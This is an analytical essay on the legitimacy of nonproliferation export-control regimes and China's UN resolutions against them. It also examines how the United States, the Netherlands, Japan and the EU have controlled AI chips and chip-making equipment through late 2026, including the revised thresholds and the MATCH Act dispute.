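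Recipient states argue from these texts, roughly, that a country is entitled to buy if it has joined the treaties, opened its plants to inspectors and not been found in breach. They object that a group of competing exporters instead meets in private and refuses such a country on suspicion, without making a charge it could answer. They add that the group's conditions go beyond the treaty. Since 2011, for example, the nuclear suppliers' guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing plants have asked buyers to accept wider inspection powers than the NPT requires. Beck, who wants stricter controls, concedes that the group's practice of approving sales only when satisfied that they will not contribute to proliferation may conflict with Article IV.

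The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has made this case at successive summits. Its members object to "undue restrictions" on exports for peaceful purposes and want universal agreements that all states negotiate. According to Beck, the movement has also described the Australia Group as part of a Western scheme to retain industrial supremacy and control global markets. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that critics elsewhere liken the regimes to "a cartel", the label French officials feared in 1974.

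Iranian diplomats argued that the Australia Group had no legitimate role once the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Iran could also object to its treatment in nuclear trade. In the 1990s it was a party to the NPT, and inspectors had not accused it of any violation, yet in 1997 the United States persuaded Ukraine, with a promise of compensation, not to supply a turbine for the Iranian power reactor at Bushehr.

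India had no claim under Article IV because it had refused to join the NPT, so it complained about inequality instead. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid". India also resented a 1993 deal in which Washington induced Russia to drop a transfer of cryogenic engine technology to the Indian space programme in exchange for cooperation in space. Such engines are good for launching satellites but impractical for most missiles, because their fuel has to stay extremely cold. American and European companies had competed for the same contract, so many Indians suspected a commercial motive.

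### Four resolutions from China

China took up the complaint at the UN in 2021. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but has failed to get into the other three main regimes. Its first resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (UN General Assembly, 2021), passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, so fewer than half of the states taking part supported it. A second version won 94 votes in 2022 (Elcano gives 88, probably the count from the earlier committee vote). The third, UN General Assembly (2024), passed by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions. The number of votes against was the same as in 2021, and the gains came mostly from states that had previously abstained or not voted.

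The Assembly adopted a fourth version in early December 2026. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, linked it to the rapid development of artificial intelligence and a widening technological gap between rich and poor countries. He also accused unnamed states of building a "technological iron curtain". Yicai (2026) reported that another spokeswoman, speaking after the committee stage a month earlier, had stressed that the text urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. That request echoes Article XI.

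China won more support partly by asking for less. UN General Assembly (2022) called for control arrangements to be "open to participation by all States". That phrase came from the Non-Aligned Movement and fit poorly with China's own decision, six years earlier, to block India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. By 2024 the text called only for the arrangements to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". The same revision added a complaint, clearly aimed at the United States, about "unilateral coercive measures" and attempts to impose them through control arrangements.

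The resolutions also claim broader rights than the treaties they invoke provide. Article IV of the NPT gives parties rights concerning nuclear energy. China's text extends the right to the fullest possible exchange to "all States" and to equipment and technology of every kind. That right would cover countries that never joined the NPT, as well as buyers of missile parts or computer chips, although no treaty guarantees anyone access to those goods. The resolutions are not binding, so this remains a political claim.

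A report to the UN General Assembly (2024) records the 2024 committee vote by country and shows that opinion closely follows membership. The committee approved the draft by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions.

| Group of states | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (48) | 6 | 40 | 2 |
| Australia Group (42) | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| Members of none of the four main regimes | 96 | 13 | 22 |

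The six nuclear suppliers in favour were Belarus, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa. Most of the 13 opponents from outside the regimes were small European countries or close partners of the United States, such as Israel and Palau.

India abstained on the whole draft and voted against the paragraph on undue restrictions. By then it had joined the MTCR, Wassenaar and the Australia Group. India had protested against technology denial for decades but declined to condemn it after joining these regimes, although its rivalry with China would have been reason enough not to support the draft.

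A vote for a non-binding text has few consequences for a government, so it may not reliably indicate how that government treats the regimes' rules at home. Elcano writes that a few countries can discuss export controls constructively in one-on-one meetings, away from the "group pressure" of their geographical groups in UN agencies.

### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers hold that no state has a general duty to sell. Article IV names no item that a buyer can demand, and states must exercise the right it protects "in conformity with Articles I and II", which prohibit spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Speier complains that some parties ignore this phrase when they cite the treaty to justify "peaceful" plants that bring them within days or weeks of a weapon. Article III also forbids parties to export nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless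 the material comes under safeguards.

Iraq is the best evidence for the suppliers' position. It had been a party to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors had found nothing wrong at the sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret weapons programme that had relied on imported equipment. A rule allowing every party in good standing to buy such equipment would have protected Iraq's purchases. Iran's record also looked worse after the IAEA reported in 2003 that the country had concealed enrichment work for 18 years, though this does not show that a turbine for a power reactor under inspection was dangerous.

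Beck answers the charge about development with licensing figures. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce denied only 329 of nearly 11,000 applications, or about 3%. But this overall rate may hide much higher rates for a few countries, and it leaves out sales that companies never tried to make because they expected a refusal or a long delay. Beck adds that the loudest critics are often countries seeking technology for weapons programmes or advanced military equipment. That may be true, but such countries cannot make up most of the 105 governments that voted with China in 2024.

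The word "cartel" fits some controls better than others. Companies in a commercial cartel restrict supply to raise their prices, whereas exporters under the regimes lose sales and lobby against the rules. But a control can also keep new competitors out of a market, most obviously in satellite launching. Beck writes that Russia and Ukraine sought membership of the MTCR to enter that market and obtain Western technology. If joining brought these benefits, states outside the regime were at a commercial disadvantage.

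Some members share the outsiders' suspicions. Victor Mizin of the Russian foreign ministry predicted that decisions in the MTCR would depend on each country's relations with Washington, and called the regime a "powerful political-economic tool of American foreign policy". Elcano notes that governments that belong to some regimes join in criticizing those that exclude them but keep quiet about their own.

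The suppliers' claim to be protecting the treaties was most convincing in 1995, when the NPT's parties agreed without a vote that new nuclear supply should require full-scope safeguards. Most of those parties were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had adopted the same rule three years earlier. A supplier rule could therefore win wide consent at a conference where buyers had a voice. The group's later exemption for India allowed nuclear supply to a state outside the treaty without the full-scope safeguards required of the treaty's members, and non-aligned governments have cited it as proof of double standards ever since.

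### Who gets in

The regimes publish the factors members weigh when a country applies to join. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers whether the country can supply the listed items, follows the guidelines, enforces export controls set in law and complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty. Wassenaar and the Australia Group weigh similar factors in their own fields. A country that meets them all still has no right to join, because a single objection can keep it out.

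The requirement to be a supplier shuts out countries that only buy, however much the rules affect them. The MTCR has not applied it consistently. Speier describes how, from 1989, members admitted the remaining countries in NATO, the European Community and the European Space Agency, because those organisations could require their members to share some missile technology. Luxembourg and Iceland are therefore members. China, which makes and exports missiles, applied in 2004 and has still not been admitted. Its sales to Pakistan and Iran gave members a serious reason to refuse, but a recipient state could reasonably conclude that being an ally of the founders matters more than having an industry to control.

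Elcano sees a choice between two models. The Australia Group has preferred like-minded members who can agree, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group has preferred to include the important suppliers, though this brings their disputes into the group. The MTCR and Wassenaar fall somewhere between. Elcano dismisses a third model, the universal membership that China proposed in 2022, as unworkable "under any circumstances".

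### Outsiders that copy the lists

Formal declarations of support are a poor measure of acceptance. In 1995 Speier counted six governments outside the MTCR that had declared their support for it: Brazil, China, Israel, Romania, South Africa and Ukraine. Three soon became members. According to Beck, China broke its commitment by transferring missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. The number of official adherents has since fallen to three, but far more countries now use the lists.

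| How outsiders apply regime lists | Countries | Position on China's draft, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EU law makes the MTCR's list binding on EU states outside the regime | Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | All against |
| Official adherence to the MTCR | Estonia, Kazakhstan, Latvia | Kazakhstan for, the others against |
| National lists modelled on those of the regimes (examples) | Israel, Malaysia, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand | Four for, Israel against, Philippines abstained |

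Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore and Thailand all voted for a text that complains of undue restrictions, and Pakistan was one of its sponsors. All four also require their exporters to get licences for items that the regimes chose. A government can consistently want to buy more freely while controlling what it sells, but these four evidently did not find the regimes' lists too illegitimate to use.

Copying a control list is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems, because a government may do it under pressure. In 2004 investigators found that a Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Malaysia's parliament passed a strategic trade law only in April 2010, days before the prime minister went to Washington for a nuclear security summit. A country with a large electronics industry also has to reassure its foreign suppliers, and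 adopting a familiar list is an easy way to do so. Having a list does not prove that customs officers inspect shipments.

### Resolution 1540

Since April 2004, governments have also had a legal reason to control exports. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously, under the chapter of the UN Charter that allows it to bind every member state. It was worried mainly about terrorists and smugglers like Khan. The resolution requires each state to:

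- outlaw any attempt by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them
- secure and account for related materials
- police its borders
- maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports, transit and re-export, with penalties for those who break them.

The Council only recognised that national control lists were useful and called on states to develop them when necessary. It did not adopt the regimes' lists or tell any state to join. A footnote refers to the regimes indirectly by defining "related materials" as items covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national lists. Diplomats used "arrangements" for bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

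In practice, this gave the regimes' lists a wider use. A trade ministry that must suddenly control centrifuge parts and nerve-agent ingredients can translate existing entries instead of hiring specialists to write several hundred new ones. Brockmann notes that the regimes began to present their work partly as a public good that helped states carry out the resolution, and that a growing number of non-members now follow their guidelines. He does not separate the effect of the resolution from that of trade or American pressure. The resolution does not cover conventional arms or general-purpose electronics, so it offers no support for most of Wassenaar's list.

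Resolution 1540 solved one legitimacy problem by making export control a binding legal duty, but it created another because 15 governments made that law for 191. A treaty would have needed each state's consent. India objected at the time to norms imposed from outside. Pakistan, then a Council member, doubted that the Council should legislate for the world but voted in favour.

### Would a treaty or an open door help?

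The outsiders' complaints have changed how suppliers explain themselves more than what they refuse to sell. The 1995 conference asked for more openness about nuclear export controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group responded with public seminars in 1997 and 1999. The Australia Group promised in 1992 to review its restrictions on parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it kept adding items. The complaints may have had more effect on other exporters. Beck thinks the view of the regimes as "colonial holdovers" makes some emerging suppliers hesitate to adopt controls, and buyers refused elsewhere can turn to these suppliers.

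Legal form alone would not satisfy the critics. The NPT is a treaty, and India has always rejected it as unequal. Its roughly 190 parties accepted the inequality because the treaty restrained their neighbours and promised them something in return, and they can raise grievances at its regular conferences. Even so, in 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because they thought the nuclear powers had not kept their promises under the NPT.

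A treaty can discriminate in trade without causing much resentment. Since 2000 the Chemical Weapons Convention has prohibited its parties from trading certain chemicals with states that have not joined. Few governments call that a cartel, because any state can escape the ban by joining. An Iranian importer refused under the Australia Group's rules could not escape that way, because Iran had already joined the convention. The deepest objection is therefore that suppliers refuse buyers who have met their treaty obligations. A treaty would remove that objection only by obliging suppliers to sell to those buyers, which suppliers were not going to accept after Iraq.

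Open membership would give recipients the fair hearing they lack, but under the consensus rule it would also give each of them, including the suspected buyers, a veto over new controls. Speier notes that the MTCR, in its guidelines, already invites every state to adopt its controls but keeps newcomers out of its exchanges of information. Outsiders that accept this offer have no say in the restrictions they adopt.

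Other proposals would change what a cooperative buyer receives. Elcano suggests offering technology, investment or training to states that endorse a statement of principles. Beck would have suppliers move from refusing sales towards checking what happens to the goods. They would carry out inspections after delivery and make access to the buyer's site a condition of sale. An honest buyer could then prove its purposes, which it cannot do when the evidence against it is secret. When Beck wrote in 2000, only the United States regularly carried out such checks, and he admitted that suppliers still lacked the intelligence to make the change quickly.

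## What AI chip controls show so far

No supplier regime exists for AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has controlled them mainly through its own export law, and it has pressed a few allies to restrict exports of the machines that make them. By December 2026 the controls consisted of American rules that apply to foreign companies, an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan, several European national lists, and an EU list that includes items Wassenaar's members could not agree on. None of these controls is based on a treaty, and many involve no shared commitment.

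### Why chips strain any agreement

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers train large models on thousands of these chips linked together. Phones and games consoles contain processors too, so governments need a numerical limit to separate the chips they want to control from the rest.

American regulators score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is:

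312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, and its 2024 B200 scores about 36,000. Wassenaar's members have recently needed up to 21 months to turn a proposal into national law. At the rate of improvement between those two chips, the best score would roughly double in 21 months.

A few companies control the key steps in making these chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading designs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. Half a dozen governments, far fewer than CoCom needed, could therefore control most of the trade.

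The same concentration makes each government's agreement costly to its own industry. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, about €9.5 billion, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. When a Dutch minister agrees to a control, the country's most valuable company loses business. Because no other supplier can replace ASML, the Netherlands can hold back the whole group, as France did among the nuclear suppliers in 1975.

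Buyers can also use a chip without importing it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without any controlled item entering China.

### One limit and its revision

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that exporters would need a licence to send China any chip that had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-rate condition exempted gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, released that month, which scored about 5,300 but had no fast links for joining it to thousands of others.

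The A100 only just met both conditions. The government had told Nvidia by letter in late August that it would need licences. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it did the same to the H100 and sold the result as the H800. Both chips were legal, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

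The Bureau announced a revised measure on 17 October 2023 that dropped the condition on link speed, so a score of 4,800 was now enough for a chip to be controlled. It also added density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Exporters were supposed to have until mid-November to comply, but six days after the announcement the government told Nvidia that the new requirements applied to its chips immediately.

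| Chip | Score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Licence for China under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | – | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the revision, again keeping the chip just below the threshold, which was a score of 2,400 for a chip of its density. Exporters can't obey a threshold unless it is published, but publishing it encourages designs that fall just below it. Buyers also take advantage of published limits. *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford 2022) describes how North Korea and Iran turned to components just below the regimes' limits and assembled them after delivery. Ford, who ran American nonproliferation policy at the State Department,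 considers this partly a success because the controls had made the listed items harder to get.

The American revision took 375 days. Amending the Arms Trade Treaty would have taken far longer, because its parties can consider amendments only every third year and most of them must then accept the change. Amending a treaty with the Chemical Weapons Convention's short procedure would have taken about a year if nobody objected. But officials probably spent most of the 375 days working out what was wrong with the first limit and designing another, and Wassenaar's members would have had to do the same work before submitting a proposal. The Bureau was faster than a treaty or Wassenaar would have been because it did not need other governments to agree.

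Washington could also change its policy just as easily. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue. By late 2026 Washington was allowing case-by-case sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, although Nvidia had stopped selling it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Allies that had restricted their own companies' sales had no agreement to cite against any of these decisions.

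### American rules for foreign companies

The United States applies its export controls to foreign companies mainly through its foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American machines. If a company in Singapore designs an AI chip that exceeds the American limits and has TSMC make it there, the company needs an American licence to sell the chip to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. A company that ignores the rule risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers.

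U.S. AI chip controls do not require other governments' consent. They depend on how much foreign companies need American technology, much as early CoCom depended on how much Western Europe needed American aid.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office, was the most ambitious attempt to use this power. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could have bought chips almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo would have got almost none, and the rest would have faced caps. The caps would have applied to several EU members, such as Poland and Portugal, so the rule would have treated countries within the EU's single market differently.

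The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's client alert, mentions protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and during that time companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Although the rule was binding domestic law, it gave exporters less certainty than many political commitments do.

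The rule that rescinded it dealt with rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined score of more than 12 million across all the sites an operator has linked. About 760 H100s would reach that total, but only about 330 B200s, so the limit will allow fewer chips with each generation unless the Bureau raises it. The requirement does not apply to the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

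Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau released the rule three days before it took effect and is accepting comments until 19 January.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security thinks smugglers are likely to divert chips from there. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule applies even though Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand model their control lists on those of the regimes, and Brazil belongs to the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Bureau also said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

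### The understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

The October 2022 rule also restricted exports of American chip-making machines, and American manufacturers complained that ASML and Tokyo Electron would take their customers. American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington in late January 2023, and newspapers reported that they had reached a deal. The governments published no text and confirmed almost nothing about the deal's contents.

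Japan and the Netherlands then issued separate rules. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its controls from 23 July 2023. From 1 September, the Netherlands required licences for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet ones. Neither government named China as the target, and each presented the measure as its own policy.

The understanding with the United States on chip controls is the closest recent parallel to CoCom. It needed no ratification, included only the suppliers that mattered, and let ministers avoid saying they had promised Washington anything. A Dutch minister could have given the same answer that Arthur Bottomley gave the House of Commons in 1950. But deniability worked less well this time, because journalists knew about the meeting as it happened. Holland High Tech, which promotes the Dutch technology industry, says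 openly that the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales under American pressure.

The secrecy hurts the allies as well as outsiders, because without a public text nobody outside the governments involved can judge whether Washington's later demands go beyond what the two governments accepted in 2023, or whether the United States has kept its own commitments.

The Dutch have since shown that they would rather apply a control themselves than have Washington do it. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement to two older ASML models. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought those models under Dutch licensing, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington. When the Bureau claimed power over more foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. An ally could therefore avoid American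 controls on its exports by having suitable rules of its own. This gives allies an incentive to adopt such rules and may amount to a tacit bargain, but they could not hold Washington to it.

### European controls outside Wassenaar

The Dutch rule affected the rest of the EU. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a member state can add items to a national control list and notify the others. Once the European Commission publishes these lists together, any other member state can require licences for the same items. VATupdate (2023) reported that the first compilation contained Dutch and Spanish controls on chip-making equipment and quantum computers. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, which also includes a Finnish list covering high-performance chips such as graphics processors.

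Such parallel national policies are quick to adopt, but a government that lists an item alone faces pressure from Washington to do more and from Beijing to do less. Its companies can also complain that competitors in other countries face no such rule.

The Commission wanted a common list instead, but it can amend the EU list only "in conformity with" obligations and commitments that member states have accepted as regime members or by ratifying treaties. Wassenaar had adopted no decision on many of the items, in part because of Russia. In a January 2024 White Paper, the Commission asked for a way to list items that some members had blocked and the others supported. It identified its existing power to amend the list as a possible route, according to a briefing on the legal website Mondaq.

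The member states supplied the missing commitment themselves. On 23 May 2025 all 27 informed the Commission that they had agreed, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items, although Cyprus has never been a member. The European Commission treats this as sufficient in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), while acknowledging that Wassenaar had not yet listed the items. A political commitment among some of Wassenaar's members thus became, without Russia having a chance to object, the legal basis for a regulation that binds every exporter in the EU.

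The law entered into force on 15 November 2025, 176 days after the declaration. The same regulation brought Wassenaar's December 2024 decisions into EU law, about 11 months after the plenary. But the Netherlands had controlled some of this equipment since 2023, so EU members had been discussing it for much longer than 176 days.

The Commission used the same method again in 2026. Its update, announced on 14 September, combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with further commitments by member states within Wassenaar. According to The Brussels Times, the additions include tools for inspecting extreme ultraviolet masks, equipment for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. *Check your material master*, a guide from the export software company AEB, also lists equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 19 November 2026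 and took effect the next day. Some of the chips did not come under common EU control until four years after the first American limit. The delay probably did little harm, because European companies make few such chips.

EU institutions can move faster when they want to. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists seven amendments under these powers between 2021 and 2025. The six that changed the control list each took two to three months from adoption to publication. The seventh, which removed Russia from a set of general export licences after the invasion of Ukraine, took one day.

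Under the EU's common list, exporters in every member state now need a licence for the same machines, but each national government still decides whether to grant one. According to Holland High Tech, the Commission wants to spare single governments from facing foreign pressure alone. The list may do this for decisions about what to control, but the United States can still press the Dutch government about a particular sale.

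### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan group of US senators introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to remove the remaining differences between American and allied controls on chip-making equipment. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Roundup* (2026) that the bill would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing the equipment. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that country's products. The bill covers ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which make up a large part of the company's business.

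In July, members of Congress moved to add the bill and two others to the annual defence authorisation act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad.

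Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, writes that Scott's was the final approval the sponsors needed and that negotiators had softened one provision. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. Congress had not yet passed the defence act on 4 December, so none of the three bills was law.

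The Dutch government had lobbied against the MATCH Act since June. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Chinese state media had an interest in publicising the dispute, but the ministers spoke publicly, and much of the reporting came from Reuters and Politico.

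The objections concern the method more than the aim. Šefčovič said the EU shared the goal of preventing the misuse of advanced technology and insisted there was "no leakage" from European controls. The bill's sponsors evidently disagree, since they would have little reason to threaten allies whose controls already matched US ones. The Dutch also have a strong commercial motive to object because of ASML's sales, but sovereignty is easier to defend in public.

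The 150-day deadline looks short compared with past experience. After the January 2023 meeting, Japan took almost six months to bring its new controls into force, and the Netherlands took about seven. In 2025 the EU took 176 days even after its members had agreed. An ally that accepted every American demand on the first day might still miss the deadline.

### What a chip regime could look like

Proposals for something more orderly fall into four groups. They differ in how many of the supposed advantages of political commitments they would keep.

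| | Treaty among key suppliers | Small political group | Reformed Wassenaar | American rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratification | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Fast revision | Only with a short procedure for technical lists | Kept, if the members agree | Lost while any of 42 members can object | Kept |
| Secrecy | For meetings only | Kept | For meetings and licensing data | For licences and letters to companies |
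| Selective membership | Kept | Kept | Lost | No members needed |
| Deniability | Lost | Partly kept | Kept | Lost for Washington, but allies can blame it |
| What it gives up | An early start | Any legal hold on Washington | The ability to name China | The allies' consent |

Brunel (2024), in *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control*, proposes a treaty among the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, a group he calls the "Semi Allies Group". He would base it on Wassenaar, with substantial revisions. His main complaint is that Wassenaar is voluntary and that Russia's membership has exposed its weaknesses. But his choice of members does more to solve the problem than his choice of a treaty, because a treaty that included Russia and kept the consensus rule would have the same problem, while a political group without Russia would avoid it.

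A better reason for a treaty is that it would bind the United States. Dutch and Japanese companies have lost sales since 2023, while Washington has at different times restricted, allowed and taxed Nvidia's sales to China. A legal commitment would give allies some assurance that American companies would not take the business their own companies gave up. It might also give European governments some leverage over Washington, although in the 1980s they feared that a treaty would give Washington leverage over them.

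Most of the obstacles to Brunel's treaty are outside the US Senate, where support for strict chip controls is strong. None of the other five governments he names would find it simple to join. The United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so they would have to include it through unofficial offices and expect China to react furiously. The EU's highest court held in 1995 that export controls on dual-use goods belong to the common trade policy, which is the EU's responsibility. Germany and the Netherlands would probably need the EU's authorisation to sign, or the EU would have to become a party itself. A treaty would also need a procedure for changing chip limits within months, and its parties would have to accept that they could be outvoted.

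A small political group would avoid most of these problems. Taiwanese officials could attend meetings without anyone having to settle Taiwan's legal status, and ministers could start applying common limits at once. Ford recommends supplementing the existing regimes with "sub-regimes" of like-minded states. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also want the United States to rally its partners. Šefčovič's offer of coordination between equals is consistent with this approach, though he did not propose a new body.

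Such a group would look much like CoCom and would probably have the same weaknesses. A government could go ahead with a sale that the group had refused. If the group worked by unanimity, the Netherlands could block any new control on lithography, and the United States could block any new control on chips. Congress would probably see the founding text under the 2022 reporting law, so the group would be less secret than CoCom was in 1950. Equality among members would be the hardest part, because Washington would have to promise not to use its power over foreign companies against members that disagreed with it, while the MATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to use that power.

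Wassenaar would be easier to reform than to replace in one respect, since it already has technical experts and a control list that many outsiders copy. Ford doubts that it can work for this purpose. He argues that its founders expected the major powers to cooperate against a few small "rogue" states, and that it has no way to treat a major power as the problem. He would control exports more by destination than by item, because China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries makes it hard to trust any Chinese buyer's stated purpose. Wassenaar's members have never agreed to name a target country, and Russia would be very unlikely to let them name China. The members also can't expel Russia as long as they decide everything by consensus.

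Ford thinks the regimes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons remain useful because rival powers still share an interest in keeping such weapons from others. China and its rivals share no comparable interest over AI chips, so a broad regime is much less promising. The EU has already found a partial remedy within Wassenaar by acting on commitments that only some members have made. Japan, South Korea and Britain could control the same items nationally, and Wassenaar would remain a place to discuss less contentious ones.

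The current system is mostly unilateral American control. Its defenders can point to the speed of the 2023 revision, when negotiations might have taken years and let China stockpile equipment. It also requires no bargain with countries that profit from the trade. But foreign companies have a reason to remove American technology from their products if it subjects them to American law, and every company that succeeds reduces Washington's reach. Smuggling is a more immediate problem. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. American officials cannot inspect every warehouse in Singapore or Rotterdam, so they need local authorities to do it. The State Department warned in 1950 that governments would enforce an embargo less vigorously if Washington had imposed it on them.
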